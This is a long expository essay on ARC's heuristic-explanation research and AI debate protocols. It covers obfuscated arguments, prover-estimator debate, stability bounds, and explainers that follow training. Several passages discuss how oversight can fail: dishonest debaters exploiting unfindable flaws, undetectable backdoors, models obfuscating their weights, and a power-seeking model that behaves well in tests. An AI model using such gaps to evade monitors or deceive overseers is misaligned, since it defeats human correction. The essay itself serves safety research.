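A full account of what a language model has learned must list every memorized fact that, like a random phone number, can't be derived from other facts, so it matters how many such facts the weights can hold. We can measure this by training a network on random strings. Since these contain no patterns, the network can only predict them better than chance by memorizing them, and each bit of improvement in prediction is a bit stored in the weights.

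If a model with ten billion weights stores two bits of unrelated facts per weight, a complete explanation that has to make sense without the weights needs at least 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. At 16 bits per weight, that is an eighth of the model's size, so the explanation could not be a thousand times smaller than the model. The minimum may be lower for a model trained on ordinary text, because it uses some of its capacity for general patterns, which may have shorter descriptions.

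ARC's estimator can read the facts from the weights, so its explanation only has to describe how the model stores and retrieves them. The explanation could be short if the model handles all phone numbers in the same way. If the model stores every fact differently, the explanation may need a separate pointer for each one. Pointing to one of ten billion weights takes about 33 bits, so pointers for a million facts would take about 4 megabytes, a small fraction of the model's 20 gigabytes.

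### Larger tools and smaller graphs

Interpretability researchers produce partial explanations of language models, and some of their tools are larger than the parts of the model they describe. A transcoder, for example, is a network trained to imitate one part of a model, usually a block of neurons within a layer. It has many more units than the original, but researchers train it to use only a few at a time, hoping that each unit will correspond to a concept people recognize.

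Suppose a block takes in 4,096 numbers, passes them through 16,384 neurons and puts out 4,096 numbers. It has about 134 million weights. A transcoder with 131,072 units for the same block has about 1.07 billion, so a full set of transcoders this wide would be about eight times as large as the blocks they imitate. Researchers make transcoders wide so that people can read them. ARC's explanations don't have to be readable, so a good one may not need to be so large.

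An attribution graph covers much less, since it shows only which transcoder units contributed to one output for one prompt and how they influenced each other. If naming a unit takes 17 bits, a thousand connections, each between two units, take about 34,000 bits, plus a few more to say which layer each unit is in. This is tiny compared with the model, but the graph can't be interpreted without the transcoders and the descriptions of their units. So, as in ARC's plan, there is a very large shared explanation and a small addition for each question.

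Neither part is complete, because a transcoder doesn't reproduce its block exactly and the graph includes the difference as an unexplained contribution. A graph for the answer "70%" could show the trapped queen and a weak pawn structure and still leave out much of what produced the number. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models, and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

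## If the argument is as large as the model, do obfuscated arguments return?

If an explanation is as large as a language model, no person can read it all. Debate is meant for arguments that people can't read in full, but it fails when an argument has a flaw that neither debater can locate. A model-sized explanation might have such a flaw.

The simplest defense is to stop splitting claims into smaller ones. In doubly-efficient debate, one AI, Alice, writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A second AI, Bob, points to a step that looks wrong, and a person checks only that step. For example, a researcher might ask whether published studies show that caffeine helps students learn. Alice writes a verdict on every study, including whether it has a clear methodological flaw, and Bob looks for a verdict that an expert would reject. If the argument has T steps, the honest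 AI needs computation proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more than T. The number of human checks stays the same however large T is.

Bob can always find a flaw here by going through the steps in order, but Alice has to write out every step. In the earlier example of a large change to a program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the coder would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. For a learned judgment this may be impossible, because the network can reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person would need to check it.

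### Two oracles

Debate theorists describe this gap with two oracles, imaginary devices that answer any question in a single step. The human oracle, H, answers as a human judge would, and the heuristic oracle, D, answers as an AI has learned to. Either can reply "don't know", but D can answer everything H can, and more. Each of D's answers also has a longer version made up entirely of steps that H can judge.

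Suppose the AI needs t steps and the human-checkable argument has T steps. In an extreme case, T might be t¹⁰⁰. If t is 1,000, T is 10³⁰⁰, which is too many steps for anyone to write out.

Splitting the argument seems to solve this. Say Alice's argument consists of t answers from D, and each answer takes t human-checkable steps to justify, so the full version has t² steps. Alice writes down only the t answers, Bob picks one to dispute, and Alice expands that one into its t steps. This takes 2t steps in total, so with t = 1,000 it takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. If the human-checkable version has 100 such layers, the same method takes about 100,000 steps instead of 10³⁰⁰.

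But the saving depends on Bob picking the right answer to dispute. Suppose D's reply to all 1,000 questions is "don't know". Alice can still write "yes" or "no" for each of them so that exactly one is wrong. Bob may be sure that Alice's conclusion is false, just as both debaters knew that RSA-2048 was composite, but D's replies don't indicate which answer is wrong. To be certain of finding it, Bob has to ask for all 1,000 to be expanded, which brings the total back to a million steps.

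One proposed remedy was to let Bob show that Alice can't solve problems of this kind. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two new primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the result. Bob knows the primes, so he could easily expose a false answer. But Bob can't always make up similar problems with known answers. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, finding even one is infeasible. The fresh copy could also say "I don't know". The theorists never got this remedy to work in general and moved on to a different protocol.

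### One flaw in a billion steps

Now take a model with ten billion weights, or 160 billion bits, and an explanation π of the same size. We can think of π as an argument with a billion steps of 160 bits each. If one step is wrong and we check a thousand at random, the chance of finding it is one in a million. To have an even chance, we would have to check 500 million steps.

Choosing the steps more cleverly doesn't help if we can only learn whether a step is right by asking a judge about it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for this situation. Suppose the conclusion is true only if all billion steps are right. Then any checker who asks about a thousand of them will accept some flawed version of the argument almost as often as the sound one, and the two probabilities will differ by at most one in a million. This holds even if the checker can see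 the whole argument, question Alice and get help from an honest Bob. To give the right verdict 90% of the time, a checker has to ask about at least 800 million steps.

Random checks work much better when a false conclusion requires many false steps. If at least 1% of the steps have to be wrong, a thousand random checks miss all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts.

A heuristic explanation could be in either situation, depending on what we want to estimate. If a chess network's 70% comes from thousands of weak regularities, a mistake about one of them will usually shift the estimate by a small fraction of a percentage point. But in the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three rare conditions, overlooking one connection between them could make the estimate far too low.

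That example is also worse than a hidden false step. The estimator treats the conditions as independent by default, so every line of π could be correct and the estimate could still be badly wrong. The most dangerous flaw in a heuristic explanation may be an omission, and checking what the explanation contains won't reveal it.

### Letting a program read it

A program that reads a million steps a second can read a billion in about 17 minutes. ARC never intended people to read π, and if every step has a mechanical test, a program will find a single flaw among a billion. The limit that Li and colleagues proved doesn't apply here either, because it treats the judge as a black box that gives answers without showing how it reached them. Older results in complexity theory allow much stronger methods when the verifier can look inside. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would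 work for human judgment, but a network's weights are open to inspection.

However, ARC's estimator G uses the explanation π without verifying it. Under the matching sampling principle, a good explanation exists and G is accurate when given one, but G doesn't have to be able to recognize a bad one.

ARC suggests that verification would multiply G's running time by |θ|, the size of the model in bits. Roughly, this factor arises because a model with |θ| bits of weights is one of 2^|θ| possible models. If their outputs are random, the squared distance between a model's average output and the expected value is on the order of |θ| times larger for the most extreme model than for a typical one. If π isn't allowed to report that training picked such a model, G has to try about |θ| times as many inputs to detect it. For our model, an estimate that would otherwise take as long as 10,000 runs would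 take as long as 1.6 quadrillion runs, or about 50 years at a million runs a second. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible in practice.

The factor covers the worst case, but some explanations are easy to verify, such as the 23-bit explanation of the circuit that always outputs TRUE. If ARC's idea of using a compressed copy of the weights as π works, a program can detect errors in π by rebuilding the weights from it and comparing them with the originals. But the resulting estimate is reliable only if the compressed copy has no further structure, and the program has no general way to confirm that π has left none out.

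We can also test π indirectly by comparing G's estimates with what the model does. If G estimates that White wins 70% of games from some position, we can play 10,000 games from it and count White's wins. Repeating this for many random positions would expose an explanation that is wrong about common events. But nobody can test an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁸ this way, and ARC wants explanations largely because sampling can't measure such rare events.

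*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes making heuristic arguments machine-checkable, whether or not people can understand them. As a step towards this, it suggests proving a conjecture that, roughly, every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

### An explanation without a debater

ARC's explanations may also be safer than debate arguments because of how they are produced. In a debate, Alice chooses what to argue, and training rewards her for arguments that the judge accepts, so a dishonest Alice can search for an argument whose flaw nobody will find. ARC instead imagines a fixed algorithm that tracks the model's training and builds π as training goes on, without competing against an opponent or defending a conclusion.

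If researchers could show that the algorithm's explanations lead to accurate estimates, on average over the random choices made in training, they would have a guarantee without verifying any particular π. People would have to trust the algorithm, but it could be far shorter than the explanations it produces, and short enough to study. ARC expects this to work even for a training process designed to find misleading weights, because the algorithm would have access to the search.

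This is a good answer to deliberate obfuscation, because the strategy Barnes and Christiano described, in which a debater keeps adding coin-flip statements, only makes sense for someone defending a false statement.

It is less convincing as an answer to mistakes. Obfuscated arguments seem to have arisen in debates between people without anyone intending them, and an algorithm could also produce a flaw that nobody can find. A guarantee that holds on average also allows rare failures. If the explanation is badly wrong in one training run out of a million, the average error may barely change, but whoever deploys the model from that run would still be relying on a bad explanation.

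The answer also depends on where the algorithm comes from. If people write it by hand and prove that it works, there is no debater. They might instead train it by rewarding explanations that give good estimates on questions with known answers. Training would then search for explanations that score well, and some of these could be wrong about everything the questions don't cover. ARC doesn't yet have an algorithm of either kind for a large trained network.

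### Prover-estimator debate

Arguments that are too long to check remain a problem when the judge is a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new kind of debate to address this in 2025. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem and in the definition of stability.

In ordinary debate, Bob loses by failing to find the flaw in a false argument. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that Bob's estimates are wrong. In the revised version, a debate goes as follows:

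1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability then gives "yes" or "no", and Alice gets a small reward if it matches Alice's answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
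4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and a fixed rule determines whether the main claim would then be true. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities contradict the old one in the direction that Alice predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim as the main claim. The stakes are higher in each round.
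6. At the bottom, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true. Alice gains if Bob's probability was off in the predicted direction, in proportion to the size of the error.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob can respond without finding the flaw, by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. These probabilities imply that the main claim is false, which agrees with what Bob said before. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only one percentage point too low. If Alice does the same in the next round, Bob's estimate will be off by a hundredth of a point, so she gains almost nothing.

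The theorem generalizes this example. Whatever dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities Alice can't tell from the true ones, on average over the questions. Bob's strategy is a small circuit (a program of fixed size) that can call on Alice's abilities at every step.

However, Bob's circuit is small only in a limited sense, because its size in the revised proof increases with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 10¹⁸ for 20. Nobody could run the procedure that the proof uses to build the circuit, because it requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find it.

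*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an experiment in which the protocol failed, with AI agents learning to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settling into play that conveyed no information. Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that the protocol might be too restrictive to use in training exactly as written, so other versions may do better.

### Why some true arguments lose

Bob can use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose Alice's 100 subclaims together imply the main claim, and she knows that all of them are true. Bob says that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is 99% likely to be true. Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other, and each subclaim's probability is off by only one percentage point.

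If Bob does this for three rounds, the last estimate is off by one part in a million, so Alice's reward is a millionth. If the stakes increase fourfold in each round, an honest Alice would earn 1/256 against an honest Bob, about 4,000 times as much. Bob's lie removes nearly all of Alice's reward, leaving her with about as little as she would have earned with an obfuscated argument for a false claim.

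Alice needs a stable argument to be safe from this. In the revised definition, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the main claim's probability by at most ρ × ε. When all 100 subclaims have to be true, ρ is 100, because an error of one percentage point in each can take the main claim from certain to impossible.

A majority vote can be much more stable. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if most of the relevant papers support it. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support it. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the result. Bob's probabilities for the 66 would therefore have to be off by about 26 percentage points on average, and Alice could pick one that is off by at least that much. Here ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper reverses the result, and ρ is 50.

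ρ also determines the cost. With d rounds, training has to run on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal.

| Argument | Claims at the bottom | ρ | Debates needed (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, 66 of 99 papers support each claim | 970,000 | 4 | 64 |
| Three levels, 50 of 99 papers support each claim | 970,000 | 50 | 125,000 |
| Thirty levels, each claim needs both of two subclaims | 1.1 billion | 2 | 1.1 billion |

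The last row shows the argument with one flaw in a billion steps. Debate saves no work in that case, because it takes about as many debates as the argument has steps.

Li and colleagues later found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states the answers to all the subclaims. Bob first checks how sensitive the main claim is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random. In the example with 66 papers, at least 17 must be wrong if the main claim is false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one. In this protocol, Bob doesn't need to know anything about which papers are wrong. The guarantee also holds for every question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average.

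They also proved that any protocol needs at least about ρᵈ human answers if it treats human judgment as a black box. Changing the rules of debate will therefore not make unstable arguments checkable by itself. A better protocol would need to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgments, or of how the claims are related.

Rejecting these arguments doesn't make debate unsafe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a company could use debate to argue that an AI research assistant won't sabotage its work. They expect the protocol to give no answer, rather than a false one, when an argument is unstable. But they admit the protocol isn't very useful if this happens for a large share of the questions people care about.

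Obfuscated arguments might return, because AISI expects most arguments in practice to have at least one unstable point. For example, Alice may have to restate a vague question precisely before presenting a lot of evidence about the restated version. If the restatement is wrong, all of that evidence is irrelevant. The original theorems assume that both AIs already know such steps are right, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

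### Barnes's objection

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in June 2025, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. One could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and Barnes didn't think the new protocol could do this for the original examples. Irving agreed that the problem remained, and hoped for more experiments with people and better datasets for detecting it.

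Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, wasn't sure the result changed so little. If the only remaining problem is that some honest arguments lose, that should be new information for the many people who had worried about dishonest arguments winning. Pfau expects language models to keep having some success at applying what they learn from checkable questions to vaguer ones. The practical question is then how expensive it is to make them more reliable by training them with debate.

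Pfau also suggested a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X, the judge can't, and the debaters argue about whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

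The 2026 correction affects some of these points. Barnes had complained that the 2025 definition of stability required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. This ruled out any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof whose every step has to be right. The revised definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ, so Alice can now use such a proof if it is short. A long one is still impractical, because debating it takes as much work as checking every step.

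Barnes had also argued that how quickly a search of the tree produces evidence about who is lying matters more than stability, so a less stable argument can be acceptable if it is more compact. This point looks stronger after the correction, since ρᵈ depends on both the argument's stability and its depth. The main objection also survives, because the revised protocol still can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an obfuscated one, and the later result by Li and colleagues shows that this is hard to avoid. The correction doesn't affect Pfau's question about cost, but the experiment by Guan and Hou is an early sign that training could be difficult.

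Irving added that stability and compactness are not enough, because Alice also has to know the answers to the subclaims. We could make any argument stable by rewriting it with so much redundancy that a single error would show up in many places, but the AIs would not know how to answer the new subclaims.

This requirement may be the hardest for learned judgments to meet. The physics student's trust in conservation of energy is a kind of majority vote over past problems, and if the principle worked on 90% of a thousand problems, the vote is very stable. But the subclaims are about individual problems, and the student can't say whether the principle worked on, for example, the 417th.

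### Small programs that call learned heuristics

If we can't break a learned heuristic into parts, we might leave it unexplained in the argument. AISI proposes studying "small circuits on top of heuristic functions", where we understand how a model combines its parts but don't fully understand the parts themselves. For example, a short program might take a chess network's judgments of whether White's king is safe, whether the queen is active and whether the pawns are weak, and combine them into a 70% chance of winning. The program could be a few thousand bits long, compared with billions for the network, but only because we count each heuristic as a single step.

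To rely on such an argument, we have to trust that each heuristic does what its name suggests. The one for king safety might actually detect only whether the king has castled, which gives the same answer in most positions. If the program is supposed to explain the network's judgment, we also have to trust that the network reaches its answer the same way.

The argument's reliability also depends on how the heuristics' errors combine. Suppose each heuristic is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent. If the conclusion needs 20 of them to all be right, that happens only 36% of the time. If 21 heuristics instead vote on the same question, the majority is wrong only about once in a billion times. But if they all fail in the same positions, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, just like a single heuristic. Heuristics that one network learned from the same games may well share blind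 spots. AISI warns more generally that an AI could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source.

Assumptions about errors can also make such programs easier to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a way for a single AI to prove the result of a program that calls an oracle, provided that the result would stay the same if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong. The AI records its list of answers in a hash tree, a cryptographic tool that exposes any later change to them. A verifier can then test some of the answers at random. If the result can only be false when at least 1% of the answers are wrong, 200 random tests will catch a false result at least about 87% of the time. The verifier still needs a way to tell whether a given answer is right. We could check an answer about king safety by playing out the position many times, but we have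 no similar test for the meaning of "qapla".

Prover-estimator debate relies on learned heuristics too, since Bob's circuit uses Alice's abilities. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, for example because they are copies of the same model. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or context, Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything. The guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model, so people have to trust that Bob knows whatever Alice knows.

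A small top-level program might at least leave less room for deception. Researchers have shown that it can be practically impossible to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. AISI points out that most encryption techniques need large circuits, and asks whether such results would still hold if the top-level program had to be small. Nobody knows yet. A backdoor could also be inside one of the heuristics, where a small top-level program wouldn't reveal it.

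For questions on which no argument can establish the right answer, AISI also suggests a more modest goal, which is to prove that the model is honest rather than correct. Under its first attempt at a definition, a model is honest if no small circuit that calls the model's own heuristics can do much better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If a chess network met this standard, its 70% estimate could still be wrong, but the network would have no easily accessible knowledge that showed the error.

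## Can the explanation be learned alongside the model?

An explanation as large as the model is useful only if someone can find it. Nobody can try all 2^160,000,000,000 strings of 160 billion bits, but the model's weights also have too many possible settings to try, and training still finds good ones. In a 2022 post for ARC, Christiano argued that a search for the explanation could run alongside training and use about as much compute.

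### Two searches side by side

The argument assumes that we have a formal definition of a good explanation and a quick way to score one. Finding explanations is then a search problem, like finding weights that give a low error. Christiano starts from the simple hope that an explanation has no more parameters than the model. An explanation of the correlation between "happy" and "smile" in GPT-3 could then have up to 175 billion parameters.

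Suppose we look for a model by guessing, and exactly one 20-bit setting of the weights works. There are 2²⁰ settings, so we need at most about a million guesses. Finding an explanation of 20 bits or fewer takes no more guesses than that. If scoring an explanation takes no more compute than scoring a model, finding the explanation is no harder than finding the model.

When many settings of a model work, an explanation as large as the model may be much harder to find than the model itself. Say the model has 40 bits, and 2²⁰ of its 2⁴⁰ settings are good. We will probably find a good one after about a million guesses. But if only one 40-bit explanation fits that model, finding it could take a trillion guesses. To be learned alongside the model, the explanation therefore has to be no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into the model, which is 20 here. ARC's surprise accounting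 uses the same standard when it compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization behind a behavior.

Large models aren't trained by guessing, so Christiano next considers a local search, which starts from some weights, tries small random changes, and keeps a change that lowers the error. If each step needs a particular 10-bit change, a step takes about 1,000 tries and 30 steps take about 30,000. The search for an explanation can be as fast as the search for the model only if the size argument holds at every step. After each change to the model, the update that makes a good explanation of the old model fit the new one must be no larger than the change itself.

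Sometimes the explanation can clearly be learned alongside the model. For example, if we replace the final OR gate with an AND in ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE, the circuit always outputs FALSE, and we only have to change one bit of the explanation.

However, an explanation can be small overall and still fall behind. Suppose it needs no changes for 29 steps and then needs 40 new bits at once. Those 40 bits are far fewer than the 300 bits of changes to the model, but finding them takes about a trillion tries. This might happen if parts that training had added for separate reasons suddenly began to work together.

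Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, calculates how the error depends on each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Because it doesn't guess, we can no longer measure how much computation the search takes by counting tries. Christiano thinks that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too, but he doesn't derive this. Gradient descent could find explanations only if their score improved gradually during the search. The circuit suggests this may not always happen, because the pattern of NOT gates was almost useless until the pattern of AND and OR gates was in place.

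The starting assumption about size also isn't quite right, since describing a pattern in the Game of Life can take more bits than describing the rules. Christiano replaced it with the broader conjecture that finding an explanation is no harder than finding the model and running it. In 2022 there was no clear counterexample to this conjecture, but also no strong argument that it holds in the worst case.

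Christiano still gives this bet less than even odds. The main evidence for it in *Returning to ARC* is the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of surprising phenomena by hand, so gradient descent might also be able to do both. But explaining a phenomenon has often taken mathematicians much longer than noticing it. ARC needs the two to take about the same effort, and Christiano is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

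One commenter thought this sounded like a bet on P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The reply was that ARC's bet might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. One important difference is that an explainer can use information from the training process instead of having to start from the finished model.

### An explainer that watches the training

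Suppose a program picks two large primes at random and multiplies them. Someone who receives only the product has to factor it to recover the primes, which may be infeasible. But a second program that monitors the first can record the primes with almost no extra computation.

ARC wants to explain neural networks in a similar way. Under the main version of its matching sampling principle, a good explanation exists, but the principle doesn't include a way to find it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version, in which a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights θ, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation π. The seed determines every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so E can follow everything T does.

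The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and that every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E, such that for every tolerance ε:

- E takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time, or Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).
- G, given the weights T(s) and the explanation E(s), is mechanistic and meets the same limits on time and error as in the main version, except that the averages are over random seeds as well as random contexts.

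If T returns random weights, E has no time for any interesting computation, and π can be empty. If T and E both have unlimited time, T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful explanation, which is the main version of the principle. Between these extremes, ARC expects that for any limit on T's time or memory, an explainer with the same limit can find a good enough explanation.

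Training our ten-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. If E needs as many again, the total doubles. ARC calls the extra computation needed to make a system safe an alignment tax, and considers a tax of 100%, as in this case, small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. But the principle allows any constant multiple, so the tax could also be 1,000%. The tax also includes only the computation for finding π. With ε = 0.01, each estimate takes about as much additional computation as 10,000 runs of the model. A company might be reluctant to accept even a 100% tax if a competitor could skip the explanation and use that computing power to train a better model.

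The principle also does not provide a way to find E. If T always produces the same weights, for example, the code of E could contain the finished explanation. That would satisfy the principle without helping anyone who doesn't already have an explanation. For practical use, someone has to write an explainer that works on whatever weights gradient descent finds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares this task to a proof by induction. Every network starts training with random weights, so estimating the behavior of random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice after each step of gradient descent so that it still works for the new weights. If both parts worked, the advice would still be good at the end of training. But ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case, which is unfinished because the estimators for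 random networks get less accurate as the networks get deeper.

### A network with one trained layer

In 2025 ARC described its first serious attempt to handle trained weights. The network has n₀ inputs and a single hidden layer with a very large number of neurons, n₁. The weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the second-layer weights v, which combine the hidden neurons' outputs into one number, and a final activation function turns that number into the network's output. The goal is to estimate the average output when inputs are drawn from a bell curve, at least as accurately as sampling does in about the same time.

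ARC splits this into two problems. In the first, G receives a good explanation π and must be accurate for every possible v, on average over the random first layer. In the second, gradient descent trains v to match some target function, and an algorithm must produce π from the full record of training, in time proportional to the length of that record.

Cumulant propagation, the method that works for random networks, isn't suitable here. It drops most of the higher-order cumulants, but some choices of v make these larger than the low-order ones.

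ARC instead studies f, the number that goes into the final activation function. We can approximate f by a polynomial in the inputs and arrange its coefficients by degree. The degree-1 coefficients form a list of n₀ numbers, the degree-2 coefficients form an n₀ × n₀ table, the degree-3 coefficients form a cube, and so on. The polynomial uses adjusted powers, such as x² − 1 instead of x², to make terms of different degrees uncorrelated. ARC named these tables after the Hebrew letter shin.

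G can calculate the cumulants of f from the tables. Suppose there is one input x, and f(x) = x + 0.1 × (x² − 1). The degree-1 table then contains only the number 1, and the degree-2 table contains only 0.1. The variance of f is 1² + 2 × 0.1² = 1.02. The third-order cumulant is 6 × (1 × 0.1 × 1) + 8 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.6 + 0.008 = 0.608. Each term multiplies copies of the tables in a different pattern. With ten inputs, the pattern that joins three copies of the degree-2 table requires adding up 1,000 products. The full expansion of f can have terms of every degree, so there are infinitely many patterns.

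G therefore needs the tables and a way to add up the patterns. ARC supplies the tables by putting them into π. They fit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples G has to compete with. For example, with ten inputs, all tables up to degree 5 contain 111,110 numbers. A network with a million hidden neurons has a million trained weights, so the explanation would be about a ninth the size of the weights.

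ARC believes E can learn these tables in parallel with gradient descent. This is plausible because f is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs, so changing v just adds some amount to each table. The hard part is calculating that amount quickly. Adding up the contributions of a million neurons to each of the 100,000 entries in the degree-5 table would take about 10,000 times as long as running the network once.

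After each training example, gradient descent changes every weight in v in proportion to its neuron's output on that example. In a very wide layer, such as one with a million random neurons, the differences between individual neurons largely average out. The change to f then depends almost entirely on the training example, so E can calculate the new entries from the example without going through the neurons.

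ARC had not yet met the second need when it described this work. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G has enough time to add up the patterns by brute force. If the layer is only large, G has to identify patterns that contribute almost nothing, like the 0.008 above, before spending much time on them. ARC found that a pattern can contribute much only if every table in it is large in a certain sense, so G can drop a pattern once it finds a small table in it. ARC had made substantial progress this way but had no complete algorithm.

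Even a complete algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice, because it would probably be complicated. ARC also admits that the setting is narrow, since the network has only two layers, only one of them is trained, and the hidden layer must be huge. In a deeper network where every layer learns, changing one layer changes what all the later layers receive, so E could no longer add up the effects of separate training steps.

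None of ARC's research posts up to June 2026 announced a solution. That month, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and turning it into advice. The researcher added that good examples on simple models of computation would be a huge success for ARC, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

### Why not wait until training is over?

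Explaining a finished model would be simpler, because nobody would have to run an explainer throughout training. But ARC doubts, for a cryptographic reason, that this can work in the worst case.

Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It rewrites any program so that it gives the same outputs but has unreadable code. Formally, if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input and someone obfuscates one of them, nobody can tell in any reasonable time which one it was. ARC describes the effect a little more strongly, saying that an observer learns nothing from the code except how the program responds to inputs.

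Suppose ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE had far too many inputs to test, and someone obfuscated it. The new program would output TRUE on every input we tried. But we couldn't find the negated copy in the code, so we couldn't rule out that some rare input gives FALSE. Anyone who watched ARC build the circuit could have recorded, before the obfuscation, that one half negates the other.

The same thing could happen to a neural network, because its weights are also a program. There is no reason to think that ordinary gradient descent obfuscates models this thoroughly. But ARC wants methods that work even against a model that hides what it is doing, and it believes such methods have to follow training and record each new structure as it enters the weights.

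ARC envisions adding each fact the model learns to the explanation as well, such as that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, or that a certain kind of Go position calls for certain moves. If a harmful plan relied on a fact that people didn't know, the estimator could still take that fact into account. Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is inherently honest, and the ARC researcher considers that very loosely correct.

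This approach requires access to training from the beginning. Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC finished its method and took it to a company that no longer trained models from scratch but kept refining a base model from years earlier. Nobody would have an explanation of what the base model had learned. Matolcsi believed ARC would consider this possibly fatal to the plan and might have to ask the company to start again.

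It is also unclear what E should write down. ARC suggests a compressed description of the weights, but this has two difficulties. The first is that ARC doesn't know whether a training process with enough time to produce a structured model would also leave the explainer enough time to find the matching compression.

The second difficulty is that the important structure might not be visible in the stored weights. A model could begin by passing its stored weights through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and then use the output as its real weights. The stored weights might look random even if the computed weights had a lot of structure. ARC concedes that its compression idea doesn't quite work as stated, and that in such a case it may be better to compress the computed weights.

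### What should the explainer spend its time on?

A trained model has countless properties, and E doesn't have the capacity to explain them all. Matolcsi considers the problem of how to allocate that capacity crucial and extremely hard.

In the plan as Matolcsi described it in 2025, E has a budget equal to some percentage of the computing power used for training, and ARC hopes a small percentage is enough. E builds the explanation piece by piece. It uses a score that measures how good the explanation is and how much each piece matters, so it should deal with the most important and easiest pieces first. By the time the budget runs out, the explanation has to cover every part of the model that could hide deception.

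Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define such a score. A score that rewards every deeper explanation could lead E to search for the theory of gravity when the model has learned only that apples fall. E could also waste its budget trying to explain the model itself. People can't explain much of their own psychology, and a model may likewise have many quirks that it has no information about.

A score based only on the model's performance has the opposite problem. Suppose a model wants power and behaves well in tests because it expects good behavior to help it get power. The test results would be the same if the model were sincere, so explaining the motive doesn't help predict them. Matolcsi thinks the score must reward E for breaking "the model behaves well" down into "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests is a good way to get it". He saw no good plan for a language of explanations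 in which this would happen reliably.

Timing makes this harder, because most of the computation may go into teaching a model to predict text, long before it has a task such as guarding a diamond. ARC answered that E should explain why the model predicts text well, in a form general enough to adapt later to any particular behavior. Matolcsi considered this possible in theory but very daunting.

ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. Suppose a weaker, trusted model can reliably judge the stronger model's actions if it gets a lot of time for each one. We could treat the two models as a single system and ask why it so rarely reports a catastrophe. E would then mainly cover the parts of the stronger model that affect this report, and leave out others, such as its knowledge of cooking. But while Matolcsi was at ARC, nobody had a method for tracing the report back through the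 trusted model to those parts.

A more optimistic answer is that gradient descent already solves a very similar problem. A model also has limited space, yet it learns to store some things as plain facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", and to find general rules for others, without being told which is which. With the right score, the search for explanations might make the same choices. Matolcsi doubted this because gradient descent only needs to find whatever improves performance. E would always have to explain scheming, even though doing so doesn't improve the explanation of performance, without wasting space on other things that don't improve it either.

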